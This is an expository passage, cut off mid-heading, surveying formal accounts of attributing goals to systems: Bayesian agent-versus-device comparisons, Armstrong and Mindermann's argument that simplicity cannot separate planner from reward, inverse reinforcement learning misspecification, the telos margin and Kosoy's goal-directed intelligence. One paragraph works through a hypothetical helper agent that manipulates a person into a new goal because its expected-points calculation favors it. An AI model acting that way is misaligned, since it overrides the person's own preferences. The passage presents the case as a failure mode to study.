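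The agent class is also restrictive because it leaves out mistaken beliefs about the maze. The general theory allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment and to learn, but in the experiment the observer calculates the best moves from the true maze. If the triangle took a long way round because it mistakenly believed a corridor was blocked, the observer would count each wrong step as a random error, whereas a person watching would probably attribute them all to one false belief.

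The experiment shows that the method gives sensible answers when someone has chosen sensible candidates. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds, and gives this as a reason for its own move to more complex environments. Orseau and colleagues say it would be informative to find out how well the method's verdicts match human judgments.

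### Relative to an observer

Orseau and colleagues treat agency as relative to an observer, and the posterior measures how much sense each description makes to her. Her background knowledge shapes the weights, the two classes of candidates and the model of the environment. They add that a prior could also reflect limits on her computing power. An observer who couldn't solve the maze would not find the agent hypothesis useful, even if the triangle went straight to a balloon every time.

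Abel and colleagues (2025) defend a more general version of this claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Drawing on reinforcement learning, they argue that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a reference frame.

Other formal accounts of the intentional stance don't compare agents with devices. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state of the world. The interpretation maps each internal state of the system to beliefs about the hidden part, and the system must act optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This test needs no prior and no rival class of devices, but it requires access to the system's internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses only external behavior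 and treats the stance as optional, because a system can have many interpretations as an agent. The comparison with devices is meant to establish that an interpretation is worth using, which passing a consistency test doesn't show.

### Goals for patterns of cells

The triangle at least comes with a clear boundary, inputs and outputs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' rule to a world without any of these. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has them, and he wants to state it for a world in which nobody has said who that is. His worlds are cellular automata, systems of cells that change by a fixed rule, such as the Game of Life. A structure is any pattern of values on a finite set of cells, and a utility function u assigns a number to the entire history of the world.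 The probability that a structure has u as its goal is

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) needs an interpretation, because a pattern of cells has no hidden intentions for the observer to discover. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "something that wanted to maximize u chose this structure". P(structure | u) is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure over all the others that could occupy the same cells. For P(u), he suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives less weight to utility functions that take longer to describe.

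This equivalence doesn't distinguish what a thing wants from what it is for. Someone who wanted to stop a wound from bleeding would choose a bandage, so stopping the bleeding is a possible goal of the bandage itself.

Oesterheld wants to avoid attributing goals that nearly everything serves. Entropy increases in almost any environment, with or without a given structure, so its increase is no evidence that the structure has that goal. The formula avoids this because the probabilities of all the structures a chooser could pick add up to 1. Ten two-valued cells can hold 1,024 structures. Suppose 512 of them increase entropy equally well and four protect a neighboring pattern. A chooser who wants to increase entropy picks each suitable structure with probability 1/512, and one who wants to protect the pattern picks each with probability 1/4. If a structure does both, the evidence favors protection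 by a factor of 128. The entropy goal is then more probable only if its description is more than seven bits shorter.

The prior penalizes goals tailored to fit the observed structure. The goal "that exactly this structure exists" gives the structure a probability of 1, but picking out one structure among 1,024 takes about ten bits, so the goal's prior is around 1/1,024. The better fit is offset by a lower prior, which is the same trade-off as in a two-part code.

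Some structures serve no goal. Oesterheld treats utility functions as competing hypotheses, so their probabilities add up to 1 for every structure, including a meaningless one. He expects that, for a meaningless structure, only constant utility functions will have high probability. These assign the same value to every history and so don't affect any decision. (He also mentions an alternative in which a structure can have several goals or none, as a patient can have several diseases or none.) A chooser with a constant utility function picks each of the 1,024 structures with equal probability, so it takes ten bits to specify its choice. The entropy goal reduces this by only one bit, so it is the better explanation only if stating it takes less than one bit more than stating a constant utility function.

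Indifference is a much weaker rival than a device, though. An indifferent chooser would pick a checkerboard pattern on 1,000 cells with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If "there should be a checkerboard here" takes 50 bits to state, that goal is far more probable than indifference, even if a simple physical rule produced the pattern. The formula doesn't include such a rule as a competing explanation, so any sufficiently orderly structure appears to have a goal. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the comparison between histories, and he says the formula's incomputability makes this hard to check.

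He also concedes that P(u) and P(structure) are "ultimately subjective". Philosophers disagree about what rational choice is, and choosers who follow different decision theories may pick different structures, so P(structure | u) depends on which theory one assumes.

These choices have moral consequences in his theory. He defines a structure's welfare as the average of all utility functions, each weighted by its probability for that structure, and adds up the welfare of every structure at every time. Two observers with different priors over goals can therefore agree on every cell in a world's history and still disagree about how good that history is.

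## The objection that simplicity cannot separate a goal from a way of pursuing it

Orseau and colleagues assumed that the triangle in their maze finds the best route to its balloon and errs only at random, so the observer had to infer only the goal. But many human mistakes are systematic, and nobody knows a person's planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who has to infer both the planner and the goal can't do so by choosing the simplest combination, even if she knows everything about the behavior.

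Suppose an observer knows the whole policy π and how the environment responds to every action. She can already predict each move perfectly, so she would learn nothing by watching longer. A planner p and a goal R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and *Reward learning summary* concludes that at this point every compatible pair is a valid candidate.

### Any goal fits some planner

For any policy π and any goal R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that returns π for every goal. For example, a man who watches television every evening could have the goal of rowing in the Olympics, if his planner has him watch television whatever his goal is.

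In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without the weights P(p), this quantity is undefined, so behavior supports no goal over any other until the observer has a view about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

Changing the environment helps only if the observer knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that watching an expert in sufficiently different environments lets the observer infer a reward that also works in new environments, even if it isn't exactly the expert's reward. If the planner is unknown, the argument in the one-line proof still applies, however many environments the policy covers.

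An agent that wants to help the person can't solve the problem by hedging between possible goals either. A policy's regret for a goal is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the agent does, its regret for some goal is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the agent must choose once between two actions, each worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If the agent tosses a coin in that case, it gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half the maximum.

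### Three degenerate pairs

An impossibility result that allows every planner is not very surprising. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual remedy, giving simple hypotheses more weight, fails. They start with three pairs that are compatible with any policy.

The indifferent planner p_π ignores its input and always returns π. Combined with the zero goal, it describes a person who wants nothing but still acts as she does, so all the information is in the planner.

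The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Combined with the behavior-copying goal R_π, it reproduces the policy π in every situation. On this account, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, and the goal contains all the information about her behavior.

The last pair uses the negative of a planner, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the goal −R_π gives −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for the rest. Together they also produce π, because the two minus signs cancel. A person described by this pair hates everything she does and always picks the worst option by her own goal.

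A helper would treat these three people differently, because the first needs no help, the second needs help to carry on as before, and the third needs someone to stop her.

### Why these pairs are nearly as short as possible

A behavior-copying goal is short if the policy it copies has a short program. In a general programming language, the goal can include that program, run it on the current situation, and return 1 if the action matches. It doesn't need a list of rewarded moves, which takes 200 bits in a small grid and could make a simplicity prior seem enough to rule the goal out.

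To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four operations on a pair (p, R) whose policy is π = p(R):

- F₁ runs the pair to get π, builds the indifferent planner p_π and adds the zero goal.
- F₂ runs the pair to get π, builds the goal R_π and adds the greedy planner.
- F₃ does the same as F₂ and then negates both parts.
- F₄ negates both parts of the original pair, which gives (−p, −R).

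Let K_L be Kolmogorov complexity in the language L. The language is c-reasonable if none of these operations ever adds more than c bits, so that

K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c

for every pair and every one of the four operations.

Let m be the lowest complexity of any pair compatible with π. Applying F₁ to a pair of complexity m gives the indifferent planner with the zero goal, so the resulting pair has complexity at most m + c. Applying F₂ and F₃ gives the same bound for the other two pairs. All three are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

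The proof is easy because the definition of c-reasonable already assumes most of what the proof needs. The substantive claim is that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action found so far.

They concede that the claim is false for some languages. One could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the pair a sensible person would choose and every other pair has an extremely long name. That language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, because the operations turn the pair with the one-digit name into pairs with extremely long names. They say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem, and they leave it to intuition how low c has to be.

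### Reversing the goal

F₄ can be applied to every pair, including the correct one. A chess player who wants to win and looks for good moves makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose and looks for the moves that serve that aim worst. In general, (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair is compatible whenever the original is.

In a c-reasonable language, reversing the pair adds at most c bits to its complexity. It can't remove more than c bits either, because reversing the pair again restores the original.

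The reversed chess player is a more troubling case than the three degenerate pairs. An observer might exclude those pairs by stipulating that a planner should use its goal and that a goal should concern more than the next action. The reversed chess player meets both conditions, because his planner searches as far ahead as the original and depends on the goal just as much, and his goal concerns the end of the game.

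### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for a program's running time. The greedy planner evaluates the behavior-copying goal once for each action, and each evaluation runs π. With four actions, the pair therefore does about four times the necessary work. Penalizing running time might expose the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways to charge. Let α_p and α_R be programs for the planner and the goal, l the length of a program, and t the time the two take together to produce the policy's actions. Then

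Kt(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t],
KT(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t],

where the minimum is over all programs for p and R. Kt follows a 1984 measure by Leonid Levin. Under Kt, a fourfold slowdown adds only two bits (with logarithms to base 2), so it barely matters. Under KT the effect can be huge. If π takes a million operations, running it four times adds three million.

Neither measure affects the indifferent planner with the zero goal. It runs π once without using the goal, so it takes hardly longer than π. If a fast program computes the policy by planning towards a sensible goal, the indifferent planner can use that program too.

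For the greedy planner, the proof must also assume that planners receive a goal's source code and not just its values. The program for the behavior-copying goal is a recognizable wrapper around a program for π, so one can write the greedy planner to check the goal's code for that wrapper first. If it finds the wrapper, it runs the program inside once and returns the result. Otherwise, it searches through the actions as usual. This version always makes the same choices as the ordinary greedy planner, but on this goal it takes little longer than π. The same method works for the negated pair.

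This assumption is questionable because a planner that reads source code can take different amounts of time on two programs for the same goal, so the measure partly depends on how the goal is written. If planners can only query the values of particular actions, KT can penalize the two greedy pairs heavily. KT does not rule out the indifferent planner in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and they suspect that similar tricks work for many other measures. Vanessa Kosoy's counterproposal uses computation differently.

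They also reject some simpler repairs. Limiting only the goal's complexity still allows the zero goal, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the goal to have similar complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could get around this by dividing the situations into two groups with some simple rule. She could then use the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner with a behavior-copying goal in the other. By moving the dividing line, she could split the information between planner and goal in any proportion.

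### Does the sensible pair lose or tie?

These proofs do not show that a reasonable pair, one a sensible person would name, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture separately that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to minimal (Conjecture 9). Their arguments are mostly qualitative, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

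One argument is that human biases are intricate. In a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to quantify this effect exactly and account for the fact that it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair contains enough information to calculate how far the person falls short of her goal in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the first two people never fall short and the one who hates everything she does loses a point at every step.

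This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but so is the policy. The policy already determines how much more each person pays for chocolate after seeing a high number. It leaves out only that the extra payment is a mistake and not a taste.

A better argument is that such labels depend on who assigns them. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common preferences violate expected utility theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say they value. A specific reasonable pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it therefore contains information about the person who made the judgments. If it takes 1,000 independent yes-or-no judgments to separate mistakes from tastes,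 specifying the pair takes about 1,000 bits more than specifying the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and haven't found one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because no algorithm finds shortest programs in general, and nobody has found a short program for a human policy either.

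The conjecture would be false if the shortest program for the policy itself applied a sensible planner to a sensible goal. The labels would then add very few bits, since one would only have to point to the part of the program that is the goal. A path through a grid shows both possibilities. Suppose a path-finding program takes 1,000 bits, building either of the first two degenerate pairs from a program for the policy takes 50 more, and reversing a pair takes eight. The observer has a map of the grid, which adds no bits.

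| Pair | 10 × 10 grid (bits) | 100 × 100 grid (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Path-finder, "reach the marked cell" | 1,007 | 1,014 |
| Indifferent planner, zero goal | 250 | 1,064 |
| Greedy planner, behavior-copying goal | 250 | 1,064 |
| Reversed path-finder, "avoid the marked cell" | 1,015 | 1,022 |

In the small grid, the shortest program for the policy is a 200-bit list of 100 moves. The degenerate pairs use this list, and the sensible pair is 757 bits longer than the shortest of them. In the large grid, a list would take 20,000 bits, so the shortest program is the path-finder plus the number of the marked cell. The degenerate pairs now have to contain the path-finder, and the sensible pair is the shortest of the four.

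Armstrong and Mindermann would call the result in the large grid a tie, because they treat differences of up to c bits as negligible. A strict Bayesian would instead treat 50 bits as odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against the indifferent planner, and eight bits as odds of 256 to 1 against the reversed pair. But the bit counts depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding the lowest value and none for the highest, the reversed path-finder could be the shorter program. An observer who is confident because of the eight bits is therefore relying only on how someone designed the language.

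So the objection doesn't depend on Conjecture 9. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favors the wrong pair. If it is false, the right pair is among the shortest, but so are its reversal and three degenerate pairs. The shortest program for a human policy also may not divide into a planner and a goal. It may have dozens of interacting parts, and people would have to decide which of them count as the person's goal.

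### Why physics does not have the same trouble

The argument might seem to prove too much, because it would also apply to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions, such as putting the entire history into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing.

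Physics differs in two ways, though. An experimenter can start many systems in different conditions and see what the same law does with each, whereas an observer of one person sees a single policy and never sees the same planner with another goal. Also, much of physics aims at prediction, and the ambiguity is harmless for prediction because all the pairs in the table predict the same moves.

The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to give the person what she wants. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes the preference stance, which an observer takes to learn people's preferences and satisfy them, from Dennett's intentional stance, which an observer takes to predict behavior.

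Armstrong and Mindermann describe a failure in which an agent that could leave a person alone instead manipulates her into pursuing a new goal. Her behavior afterward could mean that she rationally wants the new goal, or that she still wants the old one and the agent has overridden her planner. Suppose each of 100 steps can earn at most one point. If the agent leaves her alone, she earns ten points under either goal. If it manipulates her, she earns 100 points under the new goal but only eight under the old one. An agent that gives the new goal a probability of 5 percent expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6 points from manipulation, compared with ten from leaving her alone, so it manipulates her.

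### Fixing the planner in advance

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner. This excludes the indifferent planner and the reversed pair, but it can leave a goal that copies the behavior, such as the log-probability reward in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With the planner fixed, a preference for simple goals could still help in choosing among the remaining goals.

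The assumption about how a person plans also has to be right, and her behavior may not reveal that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward under the maximum-entropy planner. If the person plans in another way, the method still returns a definite reward, but it may not be hers. For example, if she habitually turns left beside walls by mistake, the method assigns her a reward for turning left there.

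Some errors in the assumption do little damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an expert acts more randomly or less randomly than the observer assumes, the inferred reward is a scaled version of the true one, although its framework excludes experts who never act randomly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes, however, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. It characterizes exactly how far behavior can differ from an assumed planner before the error in the reward exceeds a given limit.

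### Restricting the planner to a family

An observer can instead assume that the planner belongs to a limited family and infer which member it is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) takes this approach for two-player zero-sum games. Both players follow a softmax rule with an unknown temperature τ, and their choices are more random when τ is higher. A vector of weights θ determines the payoffs. The softmax rule leaves the overall scale of the payoffs open, so a player with a low temperature and small payoffs behaves exactly like one with a high temperature and proportionally larger payoffs.

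Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming they know the length of the vector θ. They prove that behavior then determines both θ and τ, provided that the payoff features vary enough and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Assuming the wrong length does not change the inferred direction of θ. In a simulation where the assumed length was wrong by up to a factor of ten, the error in direction stayed low.

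The theorem excludes the reversed pair by requiring τ to be positive. With a negative temperature, a player would favor worse actions, and (−θ, −τ) would satisfy the same equations as (θ, τ). So when the observer considers only positive temperatures, she assumes, reasonably enough, that the players are trying to win, which the data don't show.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One family it considers is no-regret learners, whose average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. When the learner faces the same choice at every step, the observer can attribute a goal that rewards only the learner's latest action. An observer who follows these goals loses at most 1 more in total than the learner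 does. Such goals only copy the learner's behavior, and they work because the family excludes anyone who keeps making the same mistake forever.

It doesn't reveal how much the learner values the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of inferring the size of the rewards, there is a no-regret learner on which the total error grows in proportion to time. They get a better guarantee for learners that follow a softmax rule and whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. In that case, an observer who fixes the sum of the rewards can infer them from how often the learner takes each action. Similar guarantees for two other measures of error are still conjectures.

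Even a small family of planners can contain some that no amount of observation will distinguish. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown probabilities of success. Suppose he recognizes 80 percent of successes and mistakes 10 percent of failures for successes. If his two options succeed 90 and 50 percent of the time, he sees them as succeeding 73 and 45 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, over any length of time, his actions have the same distribution as those of an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those lower rates, so an observer who sees only actions can't do better than guess which user is which.

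An observer who can intervene has more success detecting confirmation bias, in which the user dismisses failures that contradict what he already believes. She makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but always recognizes failures, because he reacts to the failures just as an unbiased user would. It also wouldn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the person would do in every situation. Interventions reveal more of the policy, and they can identify the right candidate in the confirmation bias case because only two remain.

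### Learning the planner from known goals

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions another way to reduce errors in the assumed planner, which is to learn it from data. In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah asks whether machine learning could learn people's biases and rewards at the same time, and answers, "Not without more assumptions."

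Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, supply the missing information as data. They collect examples of behavior whose rewards they already know and train a network to predict the reward from the behavior, without specifying a planner. The examples show the same way of acting applied to many different goals, which the observer does not see with a single person. On simulated robot tasks, they find that the network infers rewards from badly flawed demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allow. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the method approaches the best possible inference as the amount of data grows.

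The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way when the observer doesn't know their goals as they did in the training examples. Somebody also has to know the goals in those examples. That is easy when an experimenter assigns the task, but much harder when the goal is what someone wants from her career, where the label would come from her own judgment or another person's.

### Normative assumptions

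People often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share priors beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions because the priors concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

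What people say about themselves is evidence against the behavior-copying goal only if the observer assumes that they are usually reporting what they want. Suppose a woman says that she wishes she were exercising instead of watching television, which seems to conflict with a goal that rewards watching television. Without that assumption, the behavior-copying goal still fits, because her statement is also behavior and the goal rewards her for making it.

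Armstrong's later research agenda relies on assumptions of this sort. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the agenda's starting point as partial preferences, which are simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The agenda then sorts these judgments into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function. Following the agenda requires knowing which mental model the person used for each judgment, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann had already suggested in an appendix that one might get such information by reading the algorithm, using the example of two poker algorithms that make the same call for opposite reasons.

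## Counting computation as well as description length

Whether a goal compresses a policy depends on the baseline. *Goals and short descriptions* uses a lookup table as the baseline, which lists an action for every observation. Most such tables have no pattern, so the shortest program for one is about as long as the table. In the paper's maze example, the exit earns a reward of 1 and every other position earns the same small penalty. A learning algorithm can turn this reward into a policy for leaving the maze, so a short rule for recognizing the exit can replace the whole table. The same rule works in a larger maze.

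Rohin Shah agreed that a short description is one aspect of having a goal, but he objected that it can't be enough, because the policy "always choose action A" has an extremely short description and he would not say that it pursues anything. In the 100-cell grid, "always go left" and "reach the marked cell" each replace a 200-bit table with a few bits, since any regularity makes a policy shorter to describe than a lookup table, whether or not it has anything to do with a goal. The reply to Shah was that a system that always chooses A does nothing to ensure it can keep choosing A if circumstances change, and that its supposed goal concerns only its own output and not the world. Both points seem right, but neither is about description length.

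The obvious repair is to compare the goal's length with that of the shortest program for the policy. "Always go left" then gives no saving in description length, as it should, but sensible goals give almost none either.

### Why the shortest program leaves little to save

Let U be a goal and ζ a system's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it gives to the environments it might be in. If both have programs, one can add the instruction "find the best policy for this goal under these beliefs, and break ties in a fixed order". The instruction has some fixed length c. When it yields a computable policy π, therefore,

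K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

The shortest program for π is at most c bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together, so describing π through its goal saves at most c bits. (If several policies are optimal, those that the tie-breaking rule doesn't select need some further bits to single them out.)

This constant depends little on the system, as the earlier path-finding example shows. In the 100 × 100 grid, the shortest program for the policy was 1,000 bits longer than the goal. In a grid of a billion cells, a table of moves takes two billion bits, the goal takes 30, and the shortest program takes 1,030. The goal saves far more bits relative to the table in the larger grid. But the shortest program is still 1,000 bits longer than the goal, because those bits encode the path-finder, which is the same whichever cell is marked.

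A commenter on *Goals and short descriptions* gave made-up figures for a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Recognizing checkmate takes 100 bytes of code, training the program takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained network takes a billion. He asked which of these is the complexity of the player. The player's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program of that length can train the network for a year and then play. Someone who thinks the player is much more complicated than its goal probably has in mind the billion bytes, which matter only if running time counts as well as length.

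### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* tries to measure how much better a purpose describes a system than a procedure does. The system's behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that maps its inputs and memory to its actions. Its utility complexity is, roughly, the length of the simplest utility function for which the behavior is optimal, plus a charge explained below. The measure is

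telos = behavior complexity + C − utility complexity,

where C is the number of bits needed to turn a policy into a behavior-copying goal. Since anyone can make this conversion, utility complexity never exceeds behavior complexity by more than C, and telos is never negative.

This guarantee requires utility functions defined over whole histories. A commenter described a system that always goes from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No ranking of the three states explains this, because each would have to be better than the one before it. A function of the full history can explain it by rewarding each move in the cycle.

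The extra term deals with goals that many policies satisfy, such as the zero goal. The observer adds the number of bits needed to pick out the actual policy from all those optimal for the goal, giving simpler policies higher probability. If a goal has eight equally probable optimal policies, the observer adds three bits. For the zero goal, the observer adds nearly the whole behavior complexity, so its short description gives it no advantage.

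The example of high telos is an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. Its behavior complexity is supposedly "tremendous" because it responds flexibly to obstacles, while its utility function only has to recognize paperclips. A pocket calculator is at the other extreme, because its only plausible goal, giving the right answers, is as complex to state as its behavior. Humans fall somewhere in between.

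The inequality casts doubt on the paperclip example. The AI's wide range of responses doesn't require a long program, because "consider every plan and choose the one that yields the most paperclips" produces all of them. If the AI's beliefs are computable, some optimal policy has a program no longer than the combined descriptions of the goal and the beliefs, plus a constant. The AI might follow a different optimal policy with a longer program, but then the penalty for picking out that policy increases by about the same amount. So for fixed beliefs, the AI's telos has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how varied its behavior is.

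The inequality doesn't strictly apply, because the proposal gives every system the expectations of Solomonoff's universal prior, which no program can compute. But this doesn't help much, because a perfect paperclip maximizer with these expectations would in general have no program either. An AI that someone could build would make slightly fewer paperclips than possible. The definition counts a utility function only if the behavior is exactly optimal for it, so it would not count paperclip maximization as this AI's goal.

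### Charging for the work of finding a policy

In the paperclip example, getting from the goal to the behavior takes an enormous amount of computation. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, bases her measure on this computation. She argues that a goal is worth attributing only if the policy needs difficult computation to be optimal for it.

Imagine a lock that opens for only one 1,000-bit number. A 300-bit program can check whether a number is right, but the only way to find the right number is to try one after another. The shortest program that opens the lock puts the checker in a loop, so it is only slightly longer than 300 bits. But it may have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, so nobody could run it to the end. A program that contains the number opens the lock at once, but it is at least 1,000 bits long.

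Kosoy measures description length and computation on a single scale. She represents a policy as a machine with finitely many states. A circuit calculates each step of the machine, and a program produces the circuit in advance. This gives five resources to count.

| Resource | How Kosoy measures it |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit |
| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger |
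| Precomputation time | How long the program takes to produce the circuit |
| Precomputation space | How much memory the program needs |

For a system that learns, precomputation corresponds to training, and computation corresponds to using what training produced. The complexity C is a weighted sum of all five quantities, with logarithms of the two times. This C is unrelated to the constant in the telos margin. Description has weight 1, and the other weights are relative to that. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program.

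If each doubling of the time adds one bit, trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers adds 1,000 bits. Every policy that opens the lock then has a complexity of at least about 1,000 bits, whether it searches for the number or contains it. Specifying the goal of having the lock open requires only the checker, so the goal's complexity is still about 300 bits.

With this scale, Kosoy can define her measure. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is positive, if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that

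C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. Here ζ₀ is a universal prior, in which an environment of complexity C has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᶜ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that prior and the beliefs. If the beliefs add nothing, opening the lock gives a g of about 700 bits.

The condition covers every policy that does as well as π, including π itself and the simplest alternative. The policy "always go left" is so simple that its g can't be high for any goal, which answers Shah's objection. Every policy does equally well on the zero goal, so g for that goal can't exceed the complexity of the simplest policy. Kosoy therefore doesn't need to add a penalty for goals that many policies satisfy.

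The behavior-copying goal also gives a g near zero. Anyone who has this goal can recover π by testing which actions earn the reward, so C(π) is at most C(U) plus a small constant. Since π is one of the policies that do as well as π, g can't be larger than that constant. Someone asked Kosoy whether a small wrapper around the policy would make any policy look goal-directed. She answered that what looks like a minimal overhead is very large from her point of view. To count as evidence of a goal, the overhead has to be well below zero, meaning the policy is much more complex than the goal.

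Unlike the telos margin, this measure does not require optimal behavior. A chess player who wins most of her games against strong opponents can have a high g for winning, because anything else that did as well would also need a lot of knowledge or search.

An observer might instead try to encode the policy in the beliefs, by supposing that the system expects something terrible to happen if it ever departs from π. Kosoy says that the divergence term prevents this, but its penalty for contrived beliefs seems too low. The term is infinite if the beliefs rule out something the universal prior allows. But suppose the beliefs give half their weight to the universal prior and half to a world where every departure from π is punished. As she defines the divergence, these beliefs are at most one bit away from the universal prior, however complicated π is.

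### A version without computing time

Kosoy first thought that the definition needed computing time, but she later found a version that doesn't use it. She replaces C with Kolmogorov complexity and takes Solomonoff's prior as ζ₀, so the condition becomes

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

The earlier inequality doesn't make this trivial, because it applies only when a program can compute the beliefs. Solomonoff's prior has no such program, even though every hypothesis in it does. Acting well under such beliefs can therefore require a policy far longer than the goal, however much time is available. Opening the lock gives a high g in the bounded version but not here, because the only difficulty is the search, and search time is no longer counted.

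If no computable policy does as well as π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy must be uncomputable, so every system that a computer could imitate has a finite g. In the bounded version, a policy is perfectly goal-directed if no finite machine does as well.

Kosoy says that raising the prices of the resources lowers a policy's bounded g by at most a constant, so a system that is very intelligent at low prices remains very intelligent at high ones. She thinks that a policy that is perfect at low prices also remains perfect at higher ones. With only one resource, one could therefore rank policies by the lowest price at which they become perfect.

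### No free planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about running time concerns the total complexity of a planner and a goal, whereas Kosoy compares a policy with a goal, without a planner. For Kosoy, a goal counts only if any policy that achieved it as well as the system does would have to be complex.

This excludes the indifferent planner's zero goal and the greedy planner's behavior-copying goal, as already shown. It also excludes the reversed pairs. If a strong chess player is assigned the goal of losing, resigning on the first move achieves it better than her play does, and needs almost no program and no calculation. She therefore has no goal-directed intelligence with respect to losing, but a lot with respect to winning. The pair in which a person hates everything she does fails in the same way, because every other policy scores at least as well on that goal as her policy π.

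This is an improvement, because a description language cannot separate winning from losing by more than a few bits. The improvement comes from requiring that systems be good at achieving their goals. That requirement is a claim about what counts as roughly rational, which is one of the two things Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions concern. The woman who watches television every evening and says she would rather be exercising may be telling the truth, but the measure cannot attribute that goal to her, because staying in bed would give her just as much exercise.

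Whether this is an objection depends on what the measure is for. If it is meant to describe when the intentional stance is useful, the requirement adds little to Dennett's proposal to treat the system as rational. Using it to find out what would be good for someone means assuming that she does not want the things she is bad at getting. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about this second use, where the requirement is a normative assumption, though a fairly natural one.

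Kosoy suggests that an observed policy might be the best one possible with limited computing, and that a helper could look for the best one possible with more. This fits a chess player who misses a combination because it is too deep, but not the buyers who offered more for chocolate after seeing a high number, since ignoring the number would have taken no extra thought.

### The conjecture that a high score nearly fixes the goal

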